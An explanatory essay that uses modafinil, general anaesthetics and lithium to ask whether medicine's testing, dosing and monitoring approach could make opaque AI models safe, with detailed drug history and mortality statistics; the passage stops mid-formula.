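# Medicine as a model for making AI safe without understanding how it works

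## Making a drug safe without knowing how it works

Doctors use many drugs whose workings nobody has fully explained, such as general anaesthetics and lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. They rely instead on testing the drugs in people, limiting the dose and who may take them, and monitoring for harm once the drugs are on sale. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) seem to be in a similar position, since they sell models whose inner workings they only partly understand. Over the past few years, philosophers and engineers have asked whether medicine's approach would also suit AI.

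Modafinil, which Cephalon sells in the United States as Provigil, is a tablet that keeps people awake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved it in 1998. Adults take it for excessive sleepiness from narcolepsy, shift work, or obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway closes repeatedly during sleep. Like every prescription drug in the US, it has a label, a long document in which the manufacturer explains how doctors should use it. The label includes a passage on the drug's mechanism of action, the chain of physical events by which a drug produces its effect, from the molecule it binds to the change in the patient. In Cephalon's *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), that passage begins, "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown."

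The gap dates back to at least January 2004, when the label text, FDA's *Provigil PI*, had the same sentence with the extra word "precise" before "mechanism(s)". US law doesn't bar a drug from sale because of this gap. The labelling rules for older drugs, in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), require a manufacturer who doesn't know how a drug works to state that the information is lacking, which implies that such drugs may be sold.

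If medicine can vouch for modafinil without fully understanding how it works, can AI developers vouch for a model they do not understand? Vouching for a product here means providing evidence and procedures that justify relying on its safety in a stated use.

### What "knowing the mechanism" can mean

Several paragraphs of experiments follow Cephalon's sentence, and they show that modafinil's mechanism is partly understood. In the test tube, the drug binds to and blocks the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine from the spaces between nerve cells. In animals, dopamine levels outside the cells then rise in some brain regions. Modafinil no longer promoted wakefulness in mice genetically engineered to lack the transporter, so the transporter seems to be necessary for this effect.

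Other results fit badly. Haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, cancels the wakefulness that amphetamine produces in rats, but not the wakefulness that modafinil produces. A chemical that stops the body making dopamine blocks amphetamine's action, but animals given that chemical still move about more than usual on modafinil. Prazosin, which blocks a receptor for noradrenaline, another signalling chemical, weakens modafinil's effect, but modafinil does nothing in other laboratory preparations that respond to drugs acting on that family of receptors.

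"Knowing the mechanism" can therefore mean knowing which molecule a drug binds, which pathway in the body the binding changes, or why that change helps the patient. For modafinil, pharmacologists have a decent idea of the molecule, conflicting evidence about the pathway, and little understanding of why the drug keeps a sleepy person awake. According to FDAnews' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Clinical Pharmacology Product Labeling*, the FDA asks companies to discuss a drug's mechanism at even more levels: receptors, membranes, cells, tissues, organs and the whole body. A company may have plenty to report at one level and nothing at another.

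Scientists worked out how aspirin works in stages, decades apart. Chemists at the German company Bayer made the drug in 1897, and anyone who took it could tell that it eased pain and brought down a fever. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body making prostaglandins, chemicals that, among other things, sensitise nerve endings to pain and raise body temperature. This identified the pathway and explained fairly well why patients feel better, but the details of the binding took longer. Biochemists found in the mid-1970s that aspirin attaches a small chemical group to the enzyme that makes prostaglandins, and in 1995 a crystal structure of the enzyme showed where the group sits and how it blocks the enzyme. People can therefore date the explanation of aspirin to 1971 or 1995 without disagreeing about any fact, because they may be referring to different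 steps in how the drug works.

### What a regulator approves

When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves directions for using it. Kimmelman and London (2015), in *The Structure of Clinical Translation*, argue that a drug on its own is only a substance that can affect the body, and that people who don't know how to use it will probably do harm with it. It becomes a treatment when combined with a dose, a schedule, a group of patients who stand to benefit, a list of people who must not take it, any other treatments it needs, and ways of managing its side effects. Trials test this whole package, which Kimmelman and London call an intervention ensemble, and the drug's label records it.

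The hepatitis C drug telaprevir shows why the molecule alone is not enough. Kimmelman (2012) recounts in *A theoretical framework for early human studies* that, in the first trials, telaprevir alone cut the amount of virus in patients' blood, but the virus soon came back in most of them. The response lasted when researchers gave telaprevir together with two older drugs, interferon and ribavirin. Later trials tested that combination, and it proved effective.

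Kimmelman sorts the contents of an ensemble into three dimensions: treatment, population and outcome. The table shows these dimensions for modafinil and for belimumab, an antibody for lupus (a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues).

| Dimension | Modafinil, from the label by Cephalon | Belimumab, from Kimmelman |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment: dose, schedule, route, other treatments, monitoring | 200 mg by mouth once a day, in the morning or about an hour before a shift; half the dose in severe liver disease; withdrawal at the first sign of rash | 10 mg per kg of body weight by infusion, three times at two-week intervals, then every four weeks; standard care alongside; a watch for hypersensitivity |
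| Population: diagnosis, age, exclusions | Adults with excessive sleepiness from narcolepsy, sleep apnoea or shift work disorder; nobody with a known hypersensitivity to the drug | Non-elderly adults with active lupus and particular antibodies in the blood; nobody with an earlier anaphylactic reaction to belimumab |
| Outcome: the benefit, and how long it lasts | Better wakefulness, with no claim to treat the airway obstruction behind sleep apnoea | Improvement on a lupus response index, at one year |

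Most of these entries rest on measurement. The half dose for liver disease, for instance, doesn't depend on knowing why modafinil keeps people awake. It comes from a study of nine people with cirrhosis, whose bodies cleared the drug about 60% less efficiently than normal, so its steady concentration in their blood doubled.

Patients are advised to stop taking modafinil (Provigil) if they develop any rash that does not clearly have another cause, because doctors cannot reliably tell a harmless rash from the start of a dangerous one. Cephalon also knows of no factor that predicts who will react. Even stopping at the first rash may be too late, according to the label. In trials in children, for whom the drug is not approved, 13 of 1,585 patients (0.8%) developed a rash that made them stop treatment, and one of these was a possible case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a life-threatening skin reaction.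 None of the 380 children on placebo had such a rash.

Kimmelman and London separate the search for an ensemble's best dose, timing and patients from the search for the boundaries beyond which the drug stops being useful. The boundaries matter because patients in a clinic are often older or sicker than the people in the trials, or are taking other drugs, and a doctor has to judge how far from the trial conditions the drug will still be useful. By one estimate that Kimmelman and London cite, half of all cancer drugs go to patients "off-label", outside the terms of the approval.

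Cetuximab, an antibody against colorectal cancer, shows the risk of not testing a drug on patients it isn't expected to help. It binds to a receptor that some tumours carry, so the developers admitted only patients with such tumours to the trials before its approval in 2004. Some hospitals then tried it on patients whose tumours lacked the receptor, and a review of the results found no relation between the receptor and the response. The developers knew which molecule cetuximab binds but drew the wrong conclusion about which patients it could help, and their trials could not have shown the error.

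### From animal tests to surveillance

Working out an ensemble takes years and follows a rough order. Researchers start with laboratory and animal tests, which give some idea of what the drug might do and which doses are too small to hurt anyone. In phase I, they give the drug to a small number of people, usually raising the dose until side effects appear. In phase II trials, which are still fairly small, they look for signs that the drug works and for the patients in whom it works best. In phase III, they test one well-defined ensemble in large trials, typically assigning patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment. If the results are good enough, the regulator approves the drug for the use tested in the trials. The company then sells it, and doctors, the company and the regulator collect reports of harm for as long as it stays on the market.

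Kimmelman describes the early part of this sequence as turning ignorance into risk. At the start, researchers cannot list all the ways a drug might hurt someone, let alone say how likely each one is. By phase III they have a list of expected benefits and harms with rough odds for each, and they use a large trial to check whether the odds are as good as they look. The odds are often worse. Early trials tend to make a drug look better than it is because they are small, frequently have no comparison group, and measure quick substitutes (a shrinking tumour, say) for what patients care about, such as living longer. Some failures in phase III are therefore to be expected, however well the developers do their work.

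The development of the cancer drug sunitinib, which Kimmelman and London follow from start to finish, shows how untidy the sequence can be. Its developers were looking for compounds that inhibit tyrosine kinases, enzymes involved in several cancers, and two earlier candidates had already failed, one of them as late as phase III. In preclinical studies, sunitinib acted against many kinds of tumour but also posed a risk to the bone marrow and adrenal glands. One phase I trial, in leukaemia patients, showed toxicity at high doses and no lasting responses. In another, which enrolled patients with various solid tumours, six people with three types of cancer between them responded. All six also had life-threatening side effects, including high blood pressure and tumours that collapsed so fast they left holes in the surrounding tissue.

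From those two trials, the developers learned roughly what dose and schedule to use, which cancers to pursue, and which dangers to prepare for. Pfizer, which had bought the firm developing sunitinib, then ran dozens of phase II trials. Two of them, in kidney cancer and in a rare tumour of the gut, went well enough for the FDA to grant accelerated approval before results from the large randomised trials were available. The randomised trials later confirmed the benefit, though response rates were somewhat lower.

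Most of the other trials failed. In phase II trials of sunitinib alone against cancers that had not responded in phase I, the response rate was 4.6% and the death rate 1.6%. Sunitinib failed against colorectal cancer, although the case for trying it had looked strong. It interferes with the growth of blood vessels into tumours, and another drug that does so had already worked against that cancer. Kimmelman and London argue in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* that even where the basic science is robust, only studies in people can confirm or discredit the theory behind a treatment.

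A good deal about a drug's safety is still unknown when it is approved. Cephalon had safety data on more than 3,500 trial patients, and none of those who took modafinil in the trials developed angioedema, a swelling of the face or throat that can block breathing. After the drug went on sale, there were reports of angioedema and of allergic reactions affecting several organs at once, at least one of which was fatal. Two people in the trials had swallowed 4,000 mg and 4,500 mg, at least twenty times the daily dose, without life-threatening effects, but there have since been reports of fatal overdoses, some with modafinil alone. The label now includes all of these findings, though its sentence about how modafinil works has barely changed.

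### Why neural networks invite the comparison

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Engineers choose the network's general layout and the data it learns from, but a training algorithm sets the parameters. It repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The resulting model may perform very well even though nobody designed any part of it to do a particular job. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) point out in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* that both the finished model and the optimisation process that produced it are opaque. An engineer can print out every parameter and still be unable to explain the model's behaviour, much as a chemist can draw every atom of modafinil without being able to explain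 how the drug works. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations, has so far given partial answers. This lack of understanding makes flaws hard to detect. For example, an image classifier may learn to diagnose a disease from a non-medical mark that happened to accompany it in the training images, and its developers will usually find out only when it misclassifies images where the mark is missing or misleading.

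London argued in 2019 that doctors already cope with not knowing how a drug works by relying on tests, and that AI developers can learn to do much the same with AI models. The main doubt is that harm from an AI model may not meet the conditions that make this approach acceptable in medicine. Doctors find out about a drug's dangers partly by letting some patients come to harm. This is acceptable because the damage to each patient is limited, one patient's bad reaction does not make the next patient's more likely, and doctors can usually notice the pattern in time to stop.

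## General anaesthetics: safe use with a disputed mechanism

Doctors have made patients unconscious for surgery since the 1840s, and pharmacologists still disagree about how the drugs do it. Crawford Long, an American doctor, operated painlessly on a patient under ether in 1842, but the practice spread widely after William Morton, a Boston dentist, used ether successfully in 1846. An assistant, often a nurse or medical student with little training, held a cone or handkerchief over the patient's face and kept wetting it with ether. The surgeon watched the patient's breathing and the colour of the skin and blood, and occasionally felt for a pulse.

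Some patients died, including Hannah Greener, a fifteen-year-old English girl who inhaled chloroform for a toenail operation in 1848 and was dead within two minutes. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 1999), her doctor monitored her with at most a finger on her pulse, and he knew little about the drug or how to revive her.

### Fat, proteins and circuits

The first explanations started from the fact that the brain is fatty. Perkins-McVey (2026), in *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia*, traces them from Bibra and Harless, two German scientists who thought ether dissolved the brain's fat, to the pharmacologists Hans Meyer and Charles Overton around 1900. Meyer and Overton found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. If one vapour is twice as soluble in oil as another, about half the concentration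 is enough. This Meyer-Overton correlation holds across several orders of magnitude, for substances with little else in common.

Nerve cell membranes are made largely of fats (lipids), so researchers supposed that anaesthetics act by dissolving in them. One version, which *General Anesthetics* (2025) calls the critical volume hypothesis, holds that bulky drug molecules accumulate in the membrane until it swells and deforms. Later versions attribute anaesthesia to a change in the membrane's thickness or elasticity. The usual objection, as *A Comparative Study of Common Anesthetics Propofol, Sevoflurane, Isoflurane and Ketamine* (2025) reports, is that surgical doses change membranes too little to affect the channels through which nerve cells signal.

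The British researchers Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics can bind to a pure protein with no fat present. Many proteins have oily pockets, so the Meyer-Overton correlation doesn't require a target made of fat. Researchers then focused on a few proteins on nerve cells, especially the GABA-A receptor. GABA is the brain's main inhibitory messenger, and drugs such as propofol strengthen its effect at this receptor. Textbooks and papers came to describe propofol as "GABAergic".

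*Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* (Kale, Goldstein and Pandit, 2026) checked that label against 310 laboratory studies, looking for the concentration at which each drug produces half of its maximum effect on each target. For propofol, this was 5.44 micromolar on the most common GABA-A receptor in the human brain, 3.13 on one kind of nicotinic receptor, and 4.19 on a channel called HCN1. These concentrations are so close that it is hard to call any of the three the main target. Mice without HCN1 still lose consciousness but need a 47% higher dose, so the channel seems to matter. Modafinil, by contrast, did not work at all in mice without the dopamine transporter. A few anaesthetics, such as etomidate and ketamine, are more selective. Kale and colleagues conclude that each anaesthetic acts on its own range of targets.

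The lipid theory has also regained some support. In *Single-Molecule and Super-Resolution Diffusion Quantification Unveils Reversible Enhancement of Lipid-Membrane Diffusivity*, Jepson, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that anaesthetics at surgical concentrations reversibly sped up the sideways drift of molecules within cell membranes, in line with the drugs' potency. This weakens the objection that surgical doses leave membranes almost unchanged, but it does not show that the faster drift causes unconsciousness, and Jepson and colleagues still call the molecular mechanism "a mystery". *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects* (2025) describes one hybrid account, in which chloroform and isoflurane disturb fatty patches of the membrane, which displaces an enzyme and eventually activates a potassium channel.

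Even an agreed list of targets would not explain why acting on them removes consciousness. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) reviews evidence that anaesthetics usually disrupt coordination between brain regions without silencing the brain. Under propofol, nerve cells keep firing locally and the basic hearing and vision networks stay fairly well connected, but communication among higher regions breaks down. Ketamine reorganises activity differently. *Subtype-specific modulation of inhibitory interneurons by general anesthetics* (2026) describes the circuit-level mechanisms as incompletely understood.

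### Measuring a dose without a theory

Anaesthetists can compare drugs without settling how they work. Since 1965 they have used the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), which is the concentration of a vapour in the air sacs of the lungs at which half of patients do not move in response to pain. Despite its name, MAC is a median. Researchers find it by holding patients at various steady concentrations and counting how many move at the surgeon's first cut. A drug with a lower MAC is more potent.

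This definition doesn't refer to lipids, receptors or circuits, so supporters of the lipid and protein theories would measure the same MAC. Anaesthetists use MAC as a unit of dose. Half of patients would still move at 1 MAC, so an anaesthetist gives more of the vapour or adds another drug. Blocking the body's automatic reflexes to pain takes about 1.7 to 2.0 MAC.

MAC measures movement, but a motionless patient may still be conscious. Kordas describes an experiment in which volunteers on ketamine stopped responding and later reported vivid experiences, unlike volunteers who had reached a similar state on propofol or xenon. A patient who reports nothing may also have had an experience and forgotten it. The lack of a theory is a drawback here, because nobody has a direct test for the state the drug is supposed to produce.

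### Counting the deaths

Beecher and Todd (1954), in *Study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, made the first very large count of anaesthetic deaths. They reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 surgical patients at ten university hospitals between 1948 and 1952, and judged the main cause of each. Anaesthesia accounted for one death per 1,560 patients. They estimated that it killed 2.4 times as many people as polio in 1952, and called it a major public health problem. Abajian, Arrowood and fourteen co-authors (1955) published a critique of the study the following year.

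In a later count, Phillips, Frazier and colleagues (1960), in *The Baltimore Anesthesia Study Committee*, examined 1,024 deaths after surgery. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, had panels of anaesthetists review every death within two days of a procedure at two American hospital networks. A letter in the APSF newsletter cites a very low rate from a 1987 British enquiry. *Safety in Anaesthesia*, published by Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management, gives two rates from Australia's national reviews.

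| Series | Setting | Deaths counted | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beecher and Todd | Ten university hospitals, 1948–52; 599,548 patients | Judged due to anaesthesia | 641 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Baltimore hospitals, 1953–59 | Associated with anaesthesia | 400 |
| British enquiry, from APSF | Three health service regions, published 1987 | Due solely to anaesthesia | 5 |
| Lagasse | Two US hospital networks, 1992–99; 184,472 anaesthetics | An anaesthetist's error contributed | 76 |
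| Australian reviews, from Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management | National, 1997–99 and 2000–02 | Related to anaesthesia | 13, then 18 |

The British enquiry and Lagasse's study counted different things, so the last column does not show that anaesthesia became fifteen times more dangerous between them. A frail patient who dies after a long operation may have died partly from the anaesthetic, partly from the surgery and partly from the disease. That death could count in Lagasse's series but not in the British one. Lagasse also found that some researchers counted only deaths during the operation, while others counted every death within 30 days or before the patient left hospital.

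These choices can make progress look spectacular. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine, which advises on health policy, wrote that anaesthetic deaths had fallen from 1 in 5,000 in the 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. Lagasse found only one published rate that low. It came from Harvard's hospitals and counted only deaths during surgery that were caused by anaesthesia alone, in fairly healthy patients. The rate in his own series was about 1 in 13,000.

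Reporting also varies. The apparent rise in Australia was not real, according to Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management. A British audit found 5.4 deaths from airway complications per million general anaesthetics, but *Anaesthesia Impacts Perioperative Risk and Outcomes* adds that under-reporting may have hidden three-quarters of these deaths.

Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries*, pooled 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anaesthetics. Deaths due solely to anaesthesia fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 34 in the 1990s and 2000s. The studies defined these deaths differently, and most followed patients for only a day or two. But deaths from all causes around the time of surgery, which can be counted without judging their cause, also fell, from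 10,603 to 1,176 per million. They fell even though patients in the later decades were in worse health before surgery. The fall in total deaths reflects better surgery as well as better anaesthesia, but changes in how deaths were counted are unlikely to explain the whole tenfold drop in anaesthetic deaths.

Anaesthesia has not become safer everywhere. In the most recent period, anaesthesia alone killed 25 patients per million in highly developed countries and 141 per million elsewhere, where Bainbridge and colleagues found no decline over time. *Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil* reports no statistically significant change in anaesthesia-related deaths between the years before 1990 and the three decades after. Part of the gap between richer and poorer countries may come from differences in patients, since hospitals in poorer countries do more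 emergency surgery. Much of the rest probably comes from equipment, staff and training, which Kimmelman and London would include in the ensemble around the drug.

### What made anaesthesia safer

Bainbridge and colleagues list many possible causes of the fall, including training, better drugs, choice of patients, monitoring and intensive care, but the studies they pooled lacked the detail to test any of them. The case for particular measures rests mostly on understanding how patients die.

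An unconscious patient's throat muscles go slack and can block the airway. A tube in the windpipe keeps the airway open and lets a machine breathe for the patient. If the tube goes into the gullet by mistake, the patient gets no oxygen. A capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, shows the mistake within a few breaths, because almost no carbon dioxide comes back from the stomach. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It usually reacts later, because the body has some oxygen in reserve, but it detects a shortage from almost any cause.

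Manufacturers also redesigned the anaesthetic machine to make some errors difficult. A hose for one gas no longer fits the outlet for another, and modern machines prevent an anaesthetist from setting a mixture with too little oxygen. In the mid-1980s Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum monitoring standards. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, watch breathing and circulation continuously, and use alarms for a disconnected breathing circuit or a low oxygen supply.

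It is hard to say how much the standards achieved. At Harvard's death rate of about 5 per million, even a million anaesthetics would produce too few deaths for a useful comparison of the years before and after. In highly developed countries, deaths due solely to anaesthesia had already dropped from 357 to 32 per million by the 1970s and 1980s, and then fell only to 25. Capnographs came into wide use there only in the 1980s, so earlier changes must have caused much of the decline.

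### The pulse oximetry trial

In a trial published in 1993, a Danish team, Moller and colleagues, randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to monitoring with or without a pulse oximeter in the operating theatre and recovery room. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) reviewed this trial and four smaller ones in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*.

Staff with oximeters diagnosed low blood oxygen in 7.9% of patients, against 0.4% in the control group. They responded by giving more oxygen and more naloxone, a drug that reverses the effect of opioids on breathing. Patients did no better overall. In the oximeter group, 10% had complications and 1.1% died in hospital, against 9.4% and 1.0% in the control group. Seven deaths were possibly due to anaesthesia, three with an oximeter and four without. The oximeter group did better on one measure, with staff detecting signs of a poor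 blood supply to the heart in 12 patients, against 26 in the control group.

Anaesthetists in the trial had a higher opinion of the oximeter than the results support. In a questionnaire, 18% said it had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80% felt more secure using one.

Pedersen and colleagues calculate that the trial was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in complications from 9.5% to 8%, so a substantial effect on ordinary complications is unlikely, at least in hospitals as good as Denmark's. They suggest that raising a patient's oxygen from marginal to satisfactory makes little difference to the outcome.

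The trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevent rare deaths. If anaesthesia alone kills 34 patients per million, the latest pooled rate, and oximeters halve that, then by the standard formula a trial would need nearly 2.8 million patients for an 80% chance of detecting the change. As *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* points out, no oximetry trial has had the statistical power to measure an effect on deaths, and before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of the oximeter from that of everything else that changed.

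Hospitals adopted pulse oximeters anyway. The World Health Organization includes pulse oximetry in its surgical safety checklist, and *Pulse Oximetry* (2026) credits it with reducing complications and deaths, a stronger claim than the randomised evidence supports. Few anaesthetists in rich countries would now work without an oximeter, so another large trial is unlikely. Adopting them is still defensible, because they are cheap and do little harm, and doctors know that a patient deprived of oxygen will die. But knowing how patients die doesn't tell us how many lives oximeters save, and that number remains unknown.

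### Knowing how the drugs kill

Too much anaesthetic slows and then stops a patient's breathing. It also relaxes the blood vessels and weakens the heartbeat, so blood pressure falls. Either way, the brain and heart run short of oxygen. Doctors could measure each step and work all this out without knowing why the same drug causes unconsciousness.

Anaesthetists also have a short time to act. The patient's breathing, pulse and blood pressure change within minutes, and the anaesthetist is there to monitor them. The anaesthetist can turn down the vapour, ventilate the lungs with oxygen, and give fluids or drugs to raise the blood pressure. Much of an inhaled anaesthetic then leaves through the lungs. Most patients recover if the anaesthetist acts soon enough. With lithium, by contrast, doctors must rely on blood tests to catch a dangerous level.

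Many mistakes also lead to the same few warning signs. A blocked airway, a misplaced tube, a failed gas supply and an overdose can all deprive the blood of oxygen, so an anaesthetist may notice the problem before knowing its cause. Knowing how a drug harms patients can therefore be more useful for safety than knowing how it works, since even a complete account of propofol's receptors would not help an anaesthetist detect that the breathing tube had come loose.

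The advantage disappears when the harm is slow or poorly understood. In a study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, 25.8% of elderly patients had measurable problems with memory or thinking a week after surgery, and 9.9% still had them after three months. Low blood oxygen was not a significant risk factor. In one of the Danish trials, patients monitored with an oximeter did no better on tests of memory and reaction time. The uncertainty is greater for young children. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* (2025) describes conflicting studies on whether anaesthetics damage nerve cells or protect them. An injury to a developing brain might not show until years after the operation.

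## Lithium and other drugs kept safe by blood tests

Many people with bipolar disorder take lithium at home for thirty years, so doctors can't watch them constantly as an anaesthetist watches a patient during an operation. Lithium makes the illness's episodes of mania (elation, overactivity and poor judgement) and depression less frequent, but it is poisonous at concentrations not far above those that help. Pharmacologists call this a narrow therapeutic index. Two people in the modafinil trials survived about twenty times the daily dose, but nobody should expect to survive a comparable overdose of lithium. Doctors still don't know how lithium steadies mood, and they keep patients safe mainly by measuring the lithium in their blood every few months.

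### How doctors learned to measure lithium

Nineteenth-century doctors gave lithium for gout because it forms a soluble salt with uric acid, the substance that forms crystals in gouty joints. Many of them also blamed uric acid for mania and depression. *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025) recounts that dissolving uric acid in the body would have taken toxic amounts of lithium. Manufacturers kept adding lithium to tonics and soft drinks, including 7 Up, until cases of poisoning ended the practice around 1950.

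John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, discovered lithium as a treatment through another mistake. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls the discovery "a comedy of errors". Cade suspected that manic patients had a poison in their urine, so he injected the urine into guinea pigs. To test whether uric acid made it deadlier, he used lithium urate, which dissolves well, and noticed that lithium made the animals lethargic. The lethargy was probably an early sign of lithium poisoning, since later researchers could reproduce it only with toxic doses.

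Cade took lithium himself for two weeks and then gave it to ten manic patients, at doses similar to those of the gout era. In 1949 he reported that all ten had improved and that five had gone home. Lithium made his first patient, known as WB, sick, but the mania returned without it. Cade stopped the drug, then restarted it on 3 May 1950 because the mania seemed as dangerous as the treatment. WB had seizures and died within three weeks. Cade recorded lithium poisoning as the cause but never properly reported the death, and he stopped using the drug.

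Lithium was also killing heart patients. Cardiologists had told people with heart failure to avoid salt (sodium chloride), and some recommended lithium chloride instead, which also tastes salty. Belmaker describes a wave of deaths in many countries. These patients were especially vulnerable because the kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, and retain both when the body is short of sodium.

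In Melbourne, the psychiatrist Charles Noack and the physiologist Edward Trautner thought they could make lithium safer by measuring it in the blood. Talbott had already related lithium poisoning to blood levels, and a colleague had just raised the money for a flame photometer, which identifies metals by the light they give off in a flame. Noack and Trautner started 100 patients on Cade's doses and reduced or stopped the lithium whenever symptoms of poisoning appeared. Nobody died or became seriously ill from the lithium, and all but one of the about thirty manic patients improved.

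These first patients' blood levels averaged about 1.0 millimole per litre (mmol/L), but one patient reached 2.1 without any sign of poisoning. The Danish physician Mogens Schou later found no strong relation between the level and the signs of toxicity. Watching closely for symptoms may therefore have protected these patients as much as measuring their blood levels with the photometer did.

Schou also ran some of psychiatry's first controlled trials. In 1954 he reported that lithium calmed mania in a group of patients, some of whom he had assigned to lithium or placebo by tossing a coin. In 1967 he and Poul Baastrup reported that patients had relapsed every 8 months on average before starting lithium and every 60 to 85 months while taking it. Critics at the Maudsley, a London psychiatric hospital, called this preventive effect a myth. Their doubts about the method were reasonable, since people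 often start a treatment when their illness is at its worst and might have had fewer relapses anyway. Baastrup and Schou answered them in 1970 with a double-blind trial against placebo.

France approved lithium in 1961 and Britain in 1966. In 1970 the United States became the fiftieth country to approve it, at first only for mania. Nobody could patent a natural element, so drug companies had little reason to pay for an application. According to Fountoulakis, researchers did not settle the recommended blood levels until 1976, when doctors in dozens of countries were already prescribing the drug.

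### Two theories of how lithium works

Most of the debate over how lithium works concerns two enzymes inside nerve cells. The first, inositol monophosphatase, recycles inositol, a small molecule that cells need to relay signals from their surface. Lithium inhibits this enzyme at about 0.8 mmol/L, close to the concentration in a patient's blood. The inhibition is stronger when the enzyme has more material to work on, so lithium should deplete inositol mostly in overactive cells. That would explain how it could calm mania without dulling the whole brain.

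Mice bred without the gene for this enzyme, or without a protein that carries inositol into cells, behave somewhat as if they had been given lithium. But Belmaker, whose laboratory did some of this work, no longer thinks inositol depletion explains how the drug works. In 2020 his group reported that ebselen, a compound that blocks the same enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain, did not reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests. The theory also predicts that extra inositol should work as an antidote to lithium poisoning, but it does not.

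The second enzyme, glycogen synthase kinase-3 (GSK-3), acts on more than a hundred other proteins and influences cell growth, survival and daily rhythms. Two teams showed in 1996 that lithium inhibits it directly. The inhibition constant, a rough measure of how much lithium this takes, is about 2.1 mmol/L, well above the level in most patients. Belmaker suspects that this inhibition may have more to do with lithium's toxicity than its benefit. Lithium can also inhibit GSK-3 indirectly, which may partly answer this objection. A genetic study of 40,000 people with bipolar disorder found no link between the illness and common variants of the gene for GSK-3β, the most studied form of the enzyme.

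Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, are more optimistic. They argue that many recent findings, such as those on inflammation and daily rhythms, lead back to these two enzymes. They also describe nerve cells grown from the cells of bipolar patients, which fire too readily in the dish. Lithium corrected this only in cells from patients it had helped. This connects a cellular effect to the benefit in patients, which the enzyme studies had not done, but it doesn't show what lithium does first to cause the change.

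Two recent reviews, *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* and *Lithium as a Potential Senostatic Agent in Central Nervous System Aging*, also list many effects of lithium and emphasize those on both enzymes. Belmaker doubts that such a long list means much. He points out that in every period since the 1960s, researchers have found that lithium affects whichever system was fashionable to study at the time.

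*Lithium deficiency and the onset of Alzheimer's disease* (Aron, Ngian and colleagues, 2025) has added to the dispute. They measured the metals naturally present in the brain and found that only lithium was significantly reduced in people with mild cognitive impairment, which can precede Alzheimer's. Belmaker objects that the lithium concentrations in research of this kind are often a thousand times too low to inhibit GSK-3. Even if Aron and colleagues are right, an effect at such low concentrations may have little to do with the effect of a psychiatric dose.

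This ignorance affects patients. *Glycogen Synthase Kinase-3β (GSK3β)* (Mosbah, Ghabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about a third of patients respond very well to lithium. Doctors have no laboratory test to identify these patients in advance, so they have to try the drug to find out who they are. Chemists also don't know which of lithium's effects a safer substitute would need to copy.

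### Keeping the level in range

A doctor who starts a patient on lithium has to wait before testing the blood. At first, each day's tablets add more lithium than the kidneys remove. As the level rises, the kidneys remove more, until the two amounts balance and the level stops climbing at what is called the steady state. GPnotebook's *Lithium monitoring/starting treatment*, a reference page for British doctors, says this takes four to five days. If half the lithium in the body leaves each day, which is typical, the level reaches 75% of its final value after two days and 94% after four. A doctor who tested on the second day could easily raise the dose too far.

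The level of lithium in the blood rises after each dose and then falls, so clinics take the sample 12 hours after the last dose.

The doctor then compares the result with the therapeutic range, the blood concentrations at which a drug usually works without unacceptable toxicity. *Quality statement 5*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, sets lithium's range at 0.6 to 0.8 mmol/L. NICE considers lower levels ineffective and links higher ones to more toxicity. Doctors may aim for 0.8 to 1.0 mmol/L in patients who have relapsed at ordinary levels. If the result falls outside the range, the doctor changes the dose and tests again a week later.

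The schedule in the table is based on NICE's guideline *Bipolar disorder* (2014, updated 2025), with some details from the National Health Service (NHS) Specialist Pharmacy Service.

| When | What the doctor checks |
|---|---|
| Before the first dose | Kidneys, thyroid, calcium, weight and possible pregnancy; a heart tracing for patients with heart disease or at risk of it |
| One week after starting, and after each change of dose | Lithium level, then weekly until it is stable |
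| First year | Lithium level every three months |
| Later years | Lithium level every six months; every three months for older people, people on interacting drugs or at risk of kidney trouble, people who miss doses or still have symptoms, and anyone whose last level was 0.8 or more |
| Throughout | Kidneys, thyroid, calcium and weight, usually every six months |

Doctors should also test at once if a patient relapses or seems to be poisoned, whatever the date of the next appointment.

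### Why the same tablets can become too much

The average level at steady state depends on how much lithium the patient takes and how fast the kidneys remove it. Pharmacologists express the speed of removal as clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the body completely clears of a drug in a given time. The amount removed each day is the clearance multiplied by the concentration. At steady state this equals the daily intake, so

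average concentration = dose rate ÷ clearance

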